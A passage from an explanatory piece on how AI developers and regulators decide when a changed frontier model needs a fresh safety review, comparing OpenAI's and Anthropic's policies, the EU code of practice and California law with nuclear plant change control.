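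| A published jailbreak | The failure rate of the safeguards, and whether to suspend access until engineers have fixed it |
| A serious breach, at this developer or another | Whether the fault analysis left out a cause |

The developer decides when to make most of these changes, so it can finish the review first. It can't do that when responding to a jailbreak or a breach, so it needs a deadline instead, much like the completion time in a technical specification. The reviewer should be someone who doesn't gain from the release and has the authority to delay it.

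The developer also has to decide how large a change must be to require a review. Reviewing every small adjustment to the model would be slow, and staff would soon treat the review as a formality. It makes sense to base the threshold on the margin. If the case fails when serious events double, a series of updates that each increase them by 10% will exceed the margin at the eighth update, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. The developer should therefore compare each update with the version that the analysts last studied, not the previous one.

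Developers have made some commitments of this kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights or adding major features, if they mean that earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. This is a sensible trigger, but OpenAI judges for itself whether a change meets it.

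The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full new assessment if a model represented at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with training efficiency, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. A reviewer could check these conditions more easily than whether a change was "significant". But nobody derived the factor of four from the cyber model's margin, and a model could become twice as good at breaking into computers well before it reached that threshold.

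The closest match to a plant's change control is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, must update their risk report to the EU's AI Office if further training, new tools or a material change in use undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. If a developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risk before it puts the changed model on the market. It doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval, whereas EDF had to wait for ONR's.

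Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, so the developer must at least restate the restrictions for each new version. Developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. If they materially change the framework, they must publish their justification within 30 days, which can be after the change is made.
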